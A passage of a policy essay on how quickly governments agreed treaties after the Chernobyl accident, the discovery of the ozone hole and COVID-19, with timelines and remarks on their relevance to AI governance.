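The Soviet government said nothing about the accident for two days. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident after Sweden pressed for an explanation. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, went to Moscow in early May and became the first person from outside the Soviet Union to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. In May and June the Board of Governors, the member governments that direct the agency between its yearly General Conferences, approved a meeting of experts on the causes of the accident, a special session of the General Conference, and the drafting of two conventions.

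| Date | Step | Time after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | IAEA Board decides to convene experts to draft two conventions | 25 days |
| 21 July 1986 | Experts begin work in Vienna | 86 days |
| 15 August 1986 | Experts agree on both texts by consensus | 111 days |
| 26 September 1986 | General Conference adopts both conventions | 153 days |
| 27 October 1986 | Early Notification Convention enters into force | 184 days |
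| 26 February 1987 | Assistance Convention enters into force | 306 days |
| May 1989 | Nuclear plant operators hold the first meeting of their world association | 3 years |
| September 1991 | General Conference asks for work on a safety convention | 5.4 years |
| 17 June 1994 | Diplomatic conference adopts the Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8.1 years |
| 24 October 1996 | Convention on Nuclear Safety enters into force | 10.5 years |

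Fischer calls the work of 1986 a speed record for preparing and approving agreements between governments.

### Why two conventions took only five months

The new duties were narrow and undemanding. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the draft conventions. A country where an accident happens must tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply any data it has that could help limit the harm, such as the composition of the release and the weather that will carry it. Under the Assistance Convention, a state asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, and may answer that it cannot.

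Neither convention required a government to alter a reactor or admit an inspector. A state could opt out of the notification convention's compulsory dispute settlement and could leave the convention with a year's notice. The list of accidents that states must report omits those involving nuclear weapons, although states may choose to report accidents not on the list. An accident also starts in one country but can affect many, so nearly every government could expect to receive more warnings than it gave. The notification convention's narrow scope left out lesser mishaps, and a law-journal note titled *Chernobyl* recommended amending the convention to cover nuclear incidents as well as accidents.

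Much of the wording of the 1986 conventions already existed because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted on 28 March 1979. Sigvard Eklund, then the IAEA's director general, recommended international conventions on prompt notification and mutual assistance, the same two subjects that governments took up in 1986. Fischer reports that the Board turned him down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. The agency then produced the guidelines slowly. One group of experts met in June 1982 to consider what was needed, another wrote guidelines on mutual assistance in April 1983, and a third met in May 1984 to deal with notification.

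The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) came out of the 1984 meeting and appeared fifteen months before Chernobyl. Under the guidelines, neighbouring states should report an event if radioactive material has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification convention applies nearly the same test and repeats that phrase. Both texts list much the same information to send: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather and water conditions, monitoring results, the protective measures, and how the accident is likely to develop. Both also call for contact points available day and night.

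These matches make it very likely that the 1986 drafters worked from the guidelines. The preamble of the draft Assistance Convention mentions the agency's earlier guidelines on emergency assistance; for the notification convention, the evidence is the matching wording. The guidelines had also recommended joint exercises, compatible protective measures on both sides of a border, and plans for evacuating people across it, but the notification convention contains none of these. Governments therefore made binding only the less demanding part of what experts had already recommended.

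The guidelines did little good while they were voluntary. Soviet experts had taken part in the 1984 meeting, yet their government did not warn its neighbours in 1986. Tadeusz Wojcik, whose essay Fischer cites, concluded from the two-day delay that the world had needed a binding convention after all. The guidelines were useful mainly as a starting point for negotiators once governments changed their minds. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for AI.

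Governments did not have to argue about which forum to use, because the Soviet Union and the United States both belonged to the IAEA, which had its own lawyers and nuclear specialists and a General Conference already due in September. Experts from 62 countries, including Iran and Iraq, which were then at war with each other, attended the drafting meeting. A Dutch ambassador chaired it, with deputies from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. The Soviet government also became much more open that summer. At a meeting in late August, its specialists spoke frankly about most of the defects in the reactor and its operation. If Moscow had kept denying the problem, the other governments could still have adopted a convention, but it would have meant much less without the country that had caused the accident.

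The last reason for the speed is that, under its final clauses, the notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days after the third. IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that three states consented on the day it opened for signature. Its one-month wait is therefore hard to compare with the median of nearly two years in KEI's table of treaties. The convention bound very few governments at first, but it now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A low threshold worked here because a state that promises to give warnings loses little if its neighbours join later.

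### Why binding safety rules took eight years

The IAEA's staff had wanted a convention on reactor safety since the 1960s, but member governments repeatedly refused to make safety rules binding. In 1974 the Board decided that a new series of safety codes would be recommendations, and it rejected mandatory rules again in the 1980s. After Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that responsibility for nuclear safety rested with national authorities. Chernobyl did not remove this objection. The special session that adopted the two conventions in September 1986 also agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, Hungary's delegate called the conventions merely a first step.

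The voluntary codes also weakened the case for binding ones. In 1987, replies from 47 states to an IAEA questionnaire showed that their regulatory bodies generally followed the codes. A government could cite this as evidence that it was already doing what a treaty would require. The replies could also support the case for a treaty, since binding rules would cost such governments little, but the countries with the worst reactors would have to pay.

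Between 1986 and 1991 most of the progress was voluntary. Plant managers formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1988 and 1989 to exchange information about running their plants safely, and they held its first meeting in Moscow. WANO extended worldwide the kind of cooperation that American companies had begun after Three Mile Island. Operators could do this without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Governments also invited more of the IAEA's operational safety teams, which spend about three weeks at a plant and then write recommendations. These visits rose from six in 1986 to eleven in 1989, then settled at five to seven a year. This looks like the fading interest that Downs described, although the visits continued at roughly their 1986 level.

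Work on the safety convention began only when politics changed in Eastern Europe. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an article on the treaty's adoption, links the treaty to the fall of communism in the former Soviet bloc and the safety risks there. In 1990 the IAEA had sent missions to old Soviet-designed plants in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and the German government soon decided to dismantle its five reactors of that type. At an IAEA conference in September 1991, Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed an international safety convention. Blix supported him, and that month the General Conference asked for work to begin.

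In Kingdon's terms, this was a second policy window. Chernobyl had made the danger widely known, but the opening of Eastern Europe fits the timing of the negotiations much better than the accident does. The eight-year figure is therefore slightly misleading, because governments spent more than five years without starting a negotiation and then completed one in less than three. Even that was a long time for a text whose principles the IAEA's advisers were already writing down.

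*International convention on nuclear safety*, by IAEA staff members Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes the negotiations. Legal and technical experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and the best-attended meeting drew 123 experts from 53 countries. In October 1992 they agreed that the convention should have an "incentive character", meaning that it would encourage governments to improve instead of punishing them. They also based the main duties on general principles and avoided technical detail. Fischer adds that the experts did not want to refer to the IAEA's codes, because standards change and a treaty could fix old ones in place.

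The nuclear safety experts limited the convention to civilian nuclear power plants on land, on the understanding that governments would begin talks on radioactive waste afterwards. The experts were already preparing principles on waste, and the convention's preamble affirmed the need for a waste treaty, which governments adopted in 1997. The preamble of the 1963 test ban had also promised further negotiations, but the two superpowers disagreed about inspections and had no shared organisation to take up the work.

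Old reactors were the hardest problem. Lithuania got 83 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1990s, and Slovakia and Bulgaria got more than 40 per cent, so closing a plant would have caused hardship in winter. The convention requires each state to review its existing plants and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant cannot reach the standard, "plans should be implemented" to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take energy supply and economic effects into account. The convention uses "shall" for reviews and improvements but the weaker "should" for closure, the most difficult step for these states. Fischer summarises the closure provision as a duty to close the plant, which is stronger than the wording.

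The convention relies on peer review rather than sanctions. Each party must write a report on how it meets its obligations, and the parties meet at least every three years to question one another about these reports. The parties were left to settle the details of the procedure after the convention took effect. Each meeting ends with a public report that the parties adopt by consensus, which makes it hard to single out a government that is doing badly.

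The convention's rule on entry into force gave no single state a veto, unlike the rule that still blocks the comprehensive test ban. It required 22 ratifications, 17 of them from states with at least one reactor that had operated, but it did not name particular states. The convention could therefore take effect without the United States or Ukraine, the country with the Chernobyl plant. The American energy secretary signed on the first day, as a US Congress document notes, but neither country had ratified by April 1997, six months after the convention took effect.

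### Two accidents that produced less

Three Mile Island mainly changed the United States. American companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to collect and share reports of incidents at their plants, and the national regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. In 1979, the IAEA's Board welcomed a larger safety programme as long as voluntary contributions paid for it, but was more guarded about adding staff and raising the regular budget. Judged by what governments were willing to pay, political momentum was weak from the start. But besides the guidelines, the accident also hastened an international system for reporting incidents, and the IAEA began its safety visits to plants in the following years.

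The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast and three reactors melted down. It received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. The IAEA's members approved an action plan within about six months, almost as fast as they had acted in 1986, but the plan was voluntary.

Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required plants, including existing ones, to meet the objective of avoiding releases that cause long-term off-site contamination. The parties could not agree on the amendment at a diplomatic conference in February 2015. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which states a similar aim but is not legally binding. Opponents of the amendment, including the United States, argued that it would take years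 to ratify and could leave the parties under different rules.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation abroad | No significant release | Fallout across much of Europe | Small amounts, with serious contamination only in Japan |
| General treaty duty to warn other states | None | None | In force since 1986 |
| Treaty on reactor safety | None | None | In force since 1996 |
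| Main international result | Guidelines and voluntary programmes | Two treaties in five months and a third in eight years | Action plan in six months and a declaration after four years |

The same gap in the law existed in 1979 and 1986. Eklund had pointed it out, but governments left it open until radiation crossed borders and the Soviet Union failed to warn anyone. The gap alone was therefore not enough to make them act. Cross-border harm is the most obvious difference between the two accidents, but Chernobyl was also far worse in other respects. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 people within three months, and about 116,000 people had to leave their homes that year. Three accidents are too few to separate the effect of crossing a border from the effect of scale.

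It is also unclear how much physical harm abroad was necessary to produce the conventions. A UN scientific committee later found that the health effects outside the Soviet Union were small. It estimated that the average dose in the worst-affected region of Europe would be 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, compared with about 170 from natural sources. People did not know this in 1986. Governments set very different limits for radioactivity in food, so strawberries could be considered safe in one country and forbidden in another. Alarm, confusion and Soviet silence probably did more to bring about the conventions than the radiation dose did.

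The response to Fukushima suggests that existing rules can make new ones seem unnecessary. Governments in 2011 already had treaties on warning, assistance and safety, and could say that the task was to apply them better. But the Swiss amendment would also have put pressure on the owners of old reactors to pay for improvements, which had been an obstacle in the early 1990s too. That obstacle might have defeated the amendment even without an earlier treaty. Existing rules probably made the amendment easier to refuse, but this case doesn't show that they were the main reason it failed.

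### What the conventions have done since

The Assistance Convention was soon useful. Brazil made the first request for help under it in 1987, after people in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four of them died. The convention was a response to the reactor accident at Chernobyl, but it also helped with this accident involving medical equipment.

The record on notification is more mixed. Japan's regulator informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the tsunami, a clear improvement on the Soviet silence. However, Japan was already the focus of international attention, and an open society might have reported the accident without a treaty. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plants were the source, and no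 government reported a release. The convention cannot make a state admit an accident, and it has no inspectors to investigate one.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has 98 parties, including the European Atomic Energy Community, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Its review meetings began in 1999 and oblige governments to return to the subject whether or not the public is interested. Officials have to write a report and prepare for questions from foreign colleagues. This pressure is modest, but it does not depend on another accident. The schedule can still slip, as it did when the parties postponed their 2020 meeting because of the COVID-19 pandemic and merged it with the 2023 meeting.

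Regular meetings have not guaranteed safe reactors. Japan had taken part in four before 2011, yet its Fukushima plant still lacked adequate protection against a large tsunami. Peer reviewers mostly see what a government chooses to report, and they cannot order it to make safety improvements. It is impossible to say how many accidents the meetings have prevented, because national regulators, the IAEA's visits and the operators' own association also led to improvements.

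The meetings have been better at giving governments a place to raise new concerns. Switzerland's proposal came before the parties at their 2014 meeting, three years after Fukushima, when most of the public had lost interest. After the amendment failed, the parties agreed to cover the Vienna Declaration's principles in their national reports, so a text without legal force became part of a binding reporting cycle. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a yearbook entry, records parties discussing the extra emergency measures several of them had taken because of armed conflict, a danger that hardly figured in the talks of the early 1990s.

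## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Governments have expanded the obligations in the Montreal Protocol since adopting it, whereas they have added little to those in the Chernobyl conventions. In September 1987 they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, by the end of the 1990s. By late 1992 the richer countries had agreed to stop using CFCs almost entirely from 1996, and in 2016 the parties extended the treaty to chemicals that do not harm ozone.

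The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs are non-toxic, do not burn and were cheap to make, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics.

### A deadline older than the hole

In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs survive the lower atmosphere and drift upwards for years until radiation splits them and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

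The first alarm was mostly American and focused mainly on spray cans. Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, other firms followed, and the US government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the American company DuPont's part in the treaty, reports that public interest then waned. Scientists also lowered their estimates of eventual ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. Officials kept working through what looks like the end of Downs's cycle. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* traces the diplomacy from an international action plan in 1977 to a decision in 1981 to draft a convention.

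The result was the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework for research, monitoring and cooperation that set no limits on CFCs. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution that did more to bring about the Montreal Protocol. According to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), it authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen negotiations on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target, after a workshop on the costs and effects of controls. European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were unenthusiastic. Negotiators had a mandate and a target date for a protocol eight weeks before anyone published a paper on the ozone hole.

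| Date | Step | Time from the paper on the hole |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | 11 years before |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | 8 weeks before |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | 0 |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 2.3 years after |
| March 1988 | Scientific panel confirms that CFCs destroy ozone | 2.8 years after |
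| 1 January 1989 | Protocol enters into force | 3.6 years after |
| 29 June 1990 | London revisions | 5.1 years after |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | 7.5 years after |
| 15 October 2016 | Kigali Amendment | 31 years after |

### How much the hole mattered

The British team found that ozone over its Antarctic station in early spring had fallen about 40 per cent below 1960s levels. American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the loss because the software rejected such low readings as errors. The hole had no identifiable victims, so it was a salient incident but not a focusing event in Birkland's narrow sense.

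Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, plays down the ozone hole's influence on the talks. In his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled that most scientists at the time treated the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the negotiating countries lived. The first strong evidence linking chlorine to the hole came about two weeks after governments signed the protocol.

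Other participants and scholars think the hole mattered more. Robert Reinstein, Benedick's deputy at the final session, called it "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Maxwell and Briscoe describe it as a political trigger, if not a scientific one. They think the frightening image of a "hole" drew attention that a declining trend never could have.

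These accounts can be reconciled, because negotiators could leave the hole out of their scientific case while it changed what companies and legislators expected. In the spring of 1986, American environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that society could not go on experimenting with the atmosphere. That summer, officials at DuPont and the industry's lobbying group concluded that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September, three months before formal negotiations began, the lobbying group accepted international controls.

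Even this link is uncertain. DuPont's scientists had also noticed that CFC use was growing again and calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss. The company might have changed its position for that reason alone. Because a mandate and a date were already in place, governments would probably have agreed to some kind of protocol without the hole, but they seem less likely to have agreed to a 50 per cent cut. In 1987, some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick credits the ridicule that followed with helping to secure President Reagan's support for strong controls, so public attention still helped two years after the discovery.

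### How the parties tightened the limits

Political momentum at Montreal was fairly strong by the usual signs. Governments met the deadline they had set in Vienna, and ministers took over for the last three days. But the first cuts were modest. The text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires.

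Negotiators first had to agree on what to limit. The European Community (EC) wanted to cap production only. Reinstein says it exported about 40 per cent of its output, so it could have met its own needs under a cap by exporting less, while countries that depended on imports ran short. The United States wanted to cap consumption. Reinstein and a European official worked out a compromise over dinner, which was to cap both, and asked a Swedish delegate to propose it because their own instructions did not allow them to. The treaty calculates a country's consumption as

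C = Σ dᵢ(Pᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ)

where P, M and X are the tonnes of chemical i that the country produces, imports and exports, and d is the chemical's power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. The treaty adds up the CFCs and the halons separately. A country could therefore meet the CFC limit by giving up whichever CFCs were easiest to replace.

| Meeting | Limit on CFCs, compared with 1986 | Limit on halons, compared with 1986 | Other chemicals |
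|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, 100% from 2000 | End of carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% cut from 1994 | End of HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes, by 2030; freeze on methyl bromide from 1995 |
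| Kigali, 2016 | No change | No change | 85% cut in HFCs, another group of substitutes, by 2036 |

These dates apply to developed countries, with exceptions for essential uses. In 1996, the original treaty would have allowed such a country 80 per cent of its 1986 CFC consumption, and the London schedule would have allowed 50 per cent. The Copenhagen schedule allowed almost none.

The 1987 text made later cuts easier. The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that had lost interest would have needed a large majority to stop it. The parties also had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs.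 Benedick considers these panels central to the treaty's success because they gave governments with opposing interests a common set of facts.

If an assessment supported deeper cuts in chemicals already on the list, the parties could adopt them through an adjustment. The secretariat circulated the proposal six months before a meeting. The parties tried to reach consensus and, if they failed, could decide by a two-thirds vote of parties representing at least half of total consumption. The change took effect six months after formal notice and bound every party, including any that had voted against it, without any parliament having to ratify it.

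Adding new chemicals took longer because it required an amendment. One adopted in 1997 needed 20 ratifications and then bound only the states that had ratified it, according to the University of Oregon's collection of environmental treaties. According to the United Nations handbook on the treaty, the Copenhagen adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, while the amendment adopted in London took more than 25 months to enter into force, and then only for some of the parties.

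These rules were only part of the reason for the deeper cuts. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by between 1.7 and 3 per cent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the 1987 limits had not predicted this. In another account, Benedick says that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once scientists had proved the role of CFCs. The London meeting therefore followed a second alarm, and the Copenhagen meeting followed new Arctic measurements. The original alarm over the hole had probably faded by then, but research kept producing new reasons for concern. The treaty gave governments a scheduled meeting at which to act on the findings and a way to make the new limits binding within months.

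### Bringing other countries in

To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. This reassured governments that most of their large competitors would be bound when they were. The protocol didn't require any particular state to ratify, so no small country could block it, though a group with more than a third of consumption could have.

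The text also set 1 January 1989 as the date the treaty would enter into force if enough states had ratified it. The deadline seems to have hurried governments. According to the dates in the British edition, states and the EC had deposited 30 ratifications by the end of 1988, 14 of them after 15 December. Eight arrived on 16 December alone, including Britain's. EC members had reason to act together because they planned to meet the consumption limits jointly, which may explain part of the rush.

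Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to ban imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. They also had to study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. A party that produced 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and sold 30 to a non-party would have to count all 100 as its own consumption.

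Reinstein says the trade restrictions were meant to show countries such as South Korea that they would not gain commercially by staying out of the protocol. Without the restrictions, a manufacturer there could have kept using cheap CFCs and undersold American refrigerators. Non-parties were exempt if they could show they were meeting the limits, though he says this applied only to Colombia. He recalls that every country eventually joined and that governments never had to impose the restrictions. This account relies on one negotiator's memory, and countries also had other reasons to join.

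Poorer countries had less reason to care about the problem at first. Benedick remembers an Indian diplomat telling him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of all CFCs, but demand elsewhere was growing quickly. The 1987 text allowed developing countries with low consumption per head to delay each cut by ten years. It promised them help with substitutes but specified no amounts.

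That promise was not enough, and in London the industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for the transition. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments rejected the developing countries' demand for a rule requiring companies to license their technology. The fund still removed a serious danger, because a large new producer outside the treaty could have cancelled out many of the cuts elsewhere.

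### Whether DuPont already had substitutes

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about half of the American market and 27 per cent of the world market in 1985, according to Smith (1998). It led the industry's opposition to further controls in the early 1980s, but supported an international limit from September 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs completely. One popular explanation for this change is that DuPont had secretly developed profitable substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force customers to buy them.

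Some evidence supports this view. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement in refrigeration, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal meeting. Maxwell and Briscoe show why substitutes were attractive to the company. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors to be able to make them. Customers would not resist the higher price much, because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

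Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of ozone policy, rejects the claim that a substitute was ready. *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, quotes him calling it "simply wrong" and includes the argument that the crucial technical advances came after governments had decided on the 50 per cent cut. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. That description fits a paper that Maxwell co-wrote. His 1997 article with Briscoe claims, more cautiously, that European producers feared a breakthrough but DuPont had made only limited progress.

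DuPont's research spending also suggests that it had no finished product. It stopped funding work on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. Smith found that research spending in the CFC division did not reach the company's average until 1988. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts spending on alternatives at more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The figures for the 1970s are less certain. Smith gives $3–4 million a year, while Falkner gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade. The producers began their joint programme to test alternatives for toxicity only around the end of 1987. In March 1988 DuPont officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

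DuPont's public statements are also consistent with this. Early in 1988 it told US senators that the science did not justify severe cutbacks, but it reversed itself within a week of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had effectively made the choice in 1986, when it turned back towards substitutes, and that the report only hastened it. This is a plausible account of where managers thought the business was heading, but a company sure of its new products would have had little reason to keep defending CFCs.

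Most likely, DuPont knew which chemicals might replace CFCs but could not sell them profitably unless governments restricted CFCs. The record suggests that a credible threat of regulation can lead companies to develop a replacement and then to favour limits, so governments that need an industry's consent to an agreement may not have to wait until a profitable replacement exists. DuPont also preferred an international limit to a domestic one because US producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market through the American aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

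However, DuPont had unusually little to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales, and chemists had known of plausible alternatives since the 1970s. Companies that depend on the product an agreement would restrict may respond to the same threat by fighting harder. AI developers may not have a comparable interest in limits.

Once the treaty was in place, companies that used CFCs often gave them up faster than the producers had planned. AT&T helped develop a citrus-based fluid for cleaning circuit boards, and much of the electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards. These changes took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business and made deeper cuts look affordable by the time governments met in London. Industry experts sat on the panel that advised governments on what was feasible, and Reinstein sometimes consulted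 company chemists who sat behind him during negotiations.

A drawback of relying on the producers was that they favoured HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner writes that officials in North America and Europe wanted replacements quickly and largely ignored warnings that both kinds of chemical might need regulation too. The parties agreed in 1992 to phase out HCFCs but did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. That decision was about climate change and did not follow a new ozone scare. It required rich countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. Because the treaty did not already cover HFCs, governments had to amend it, and the limits bind only the countries that ratify the amendment.

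## COVID-19 and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 harmed nearly every country at once and, by official counts, killed more than seven million people. Governments responded by writing a treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines, tests and medicines when one begins. That treaty was still not open for signature in November 2026, almost seven years after the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an emergency. Governments did finish a smaller set of changes to an older treaty, and those changes took effect in September 2025.

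### What governments did after SARS and Ebola

SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and the Chinese government was slow to report it. The existing treaty on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, covered only a few named diseases, and SARS was not one of them. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995 but made little progress until SARS frightened them. They adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, and these entered into force on 15 June 2007 (Bahrain Ministry of Health, *International Health Regulations (2005)*).

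The new regulations required every state to build up its ability to detect and contain outbreaks. Most governments had not reported doing so by the 2012 deadline. Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. WHO declared an emergency only in August, months after laboratories had confirmed the outbreak. Governments set up an emergency fund at WHO and an insurance scheme at the World Bank, but this time they wrote no new treaty. The World Bank closed the insurance scheme in 2021 after complaints that it had paid out too slowly.

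Health officials call this pattern panic and neglect, and it is close to what Downs described. But the 2005 regulations stayed in force after most people had forgotten SARS, so in 2020 governments had a binding text they could amend.

### From the emergency to an unfinished annex

| Date | Step | Time after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | 0 |
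| March 2021 | Political leaders call for a pandemic treaty | 1.2 years |
| December 2021 | WHO's members set up a negotiating body | 1.8 years |
| May 2024 | Negotiators miss their deadline | 4.3 years |
| 1 June 2024 | Members adopt amendments to the health regulations | 4.3 years |
| 20 May 2025 | Members adopt the Pandemic Agreement without its annex | 5.3 years |
| 19 September 2025 | Amended regulations enter into force for most states | 5.6 years |
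| May 2026 | Members extend the talks on the annex | 6.3 years |
| 13 November 2026 | Ninth round of talks ends without a final annex | 6.8 years |
| May 2027 | New target date for the annex | 7.3 years |

The process was slow from the start. WHO's members took 22 months to give negotiators a mandate, whereas the IAEA's Board asked experts to draft the Chernobyl conventions 25 days after the explosion. One likely reason is that the continuing pandemic occupied the health ministries that would have to negotiate. The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026), from a group that reviewed the response to COVID-19, notes that leaders from all regions joined the March 2021 call under the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". Leaders made this promise to share while rich countries were buying most of the vaccine.

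Negotiators had until the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, in May 2024 to finish the agreement. A WHO document shows the draft as it stood on 24 May, with some passages agreed, some close to agreement and some wording still disputed. Under the negotiators' principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", the agreed passages had no effect by themselves. The Assembly gave the negotiators more time. They agreed on a full text on 16 April 2025, and WHO put it before the next Assembly (WHO, 2025). Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* reports that 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

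States adopted the agreement without an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The resolution of 20 May 2025 set up a working group to write the annex (WHO, 2025), and states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted it. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

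The working group was supposed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2026. In March, the European Union's delegates said they were entering the final week of negotiations. At the end of that week, governments agreed to meet again in late April (WHO, 2026), and on 1 May they decided to ask for up to another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the annex was still unfinished after the November round and that governments aim to have it ready for the Assembly of May 2027. Because the annex is unfinished, no state has signed or ratified the agreement. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are planned for January, February and March.

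In KEI's table, treaties outside intellectual property took a median of 1.86 years to enter into force. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and the agreement then takes that long, it would become binding in the spring of 2029, more than nine years after the emergency declaration. That is probably optimistic, because the agreement needs 60 ratifications, three times the number those treaties typically needed.

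The evidence on political momentum is mixed. Governments have missed two main deadlines, but they have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025, and all of WHO's members supported extending the talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. Heads of government called for the agreement in 2021 and ambassadors now lead the talks, though this shift is normal once a negotiation becomes technical. Governments are still willing to work on the agreement but are much less willing to accept the obligations it would impose on them.

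### What rich and poor countries want from pathogen sharing

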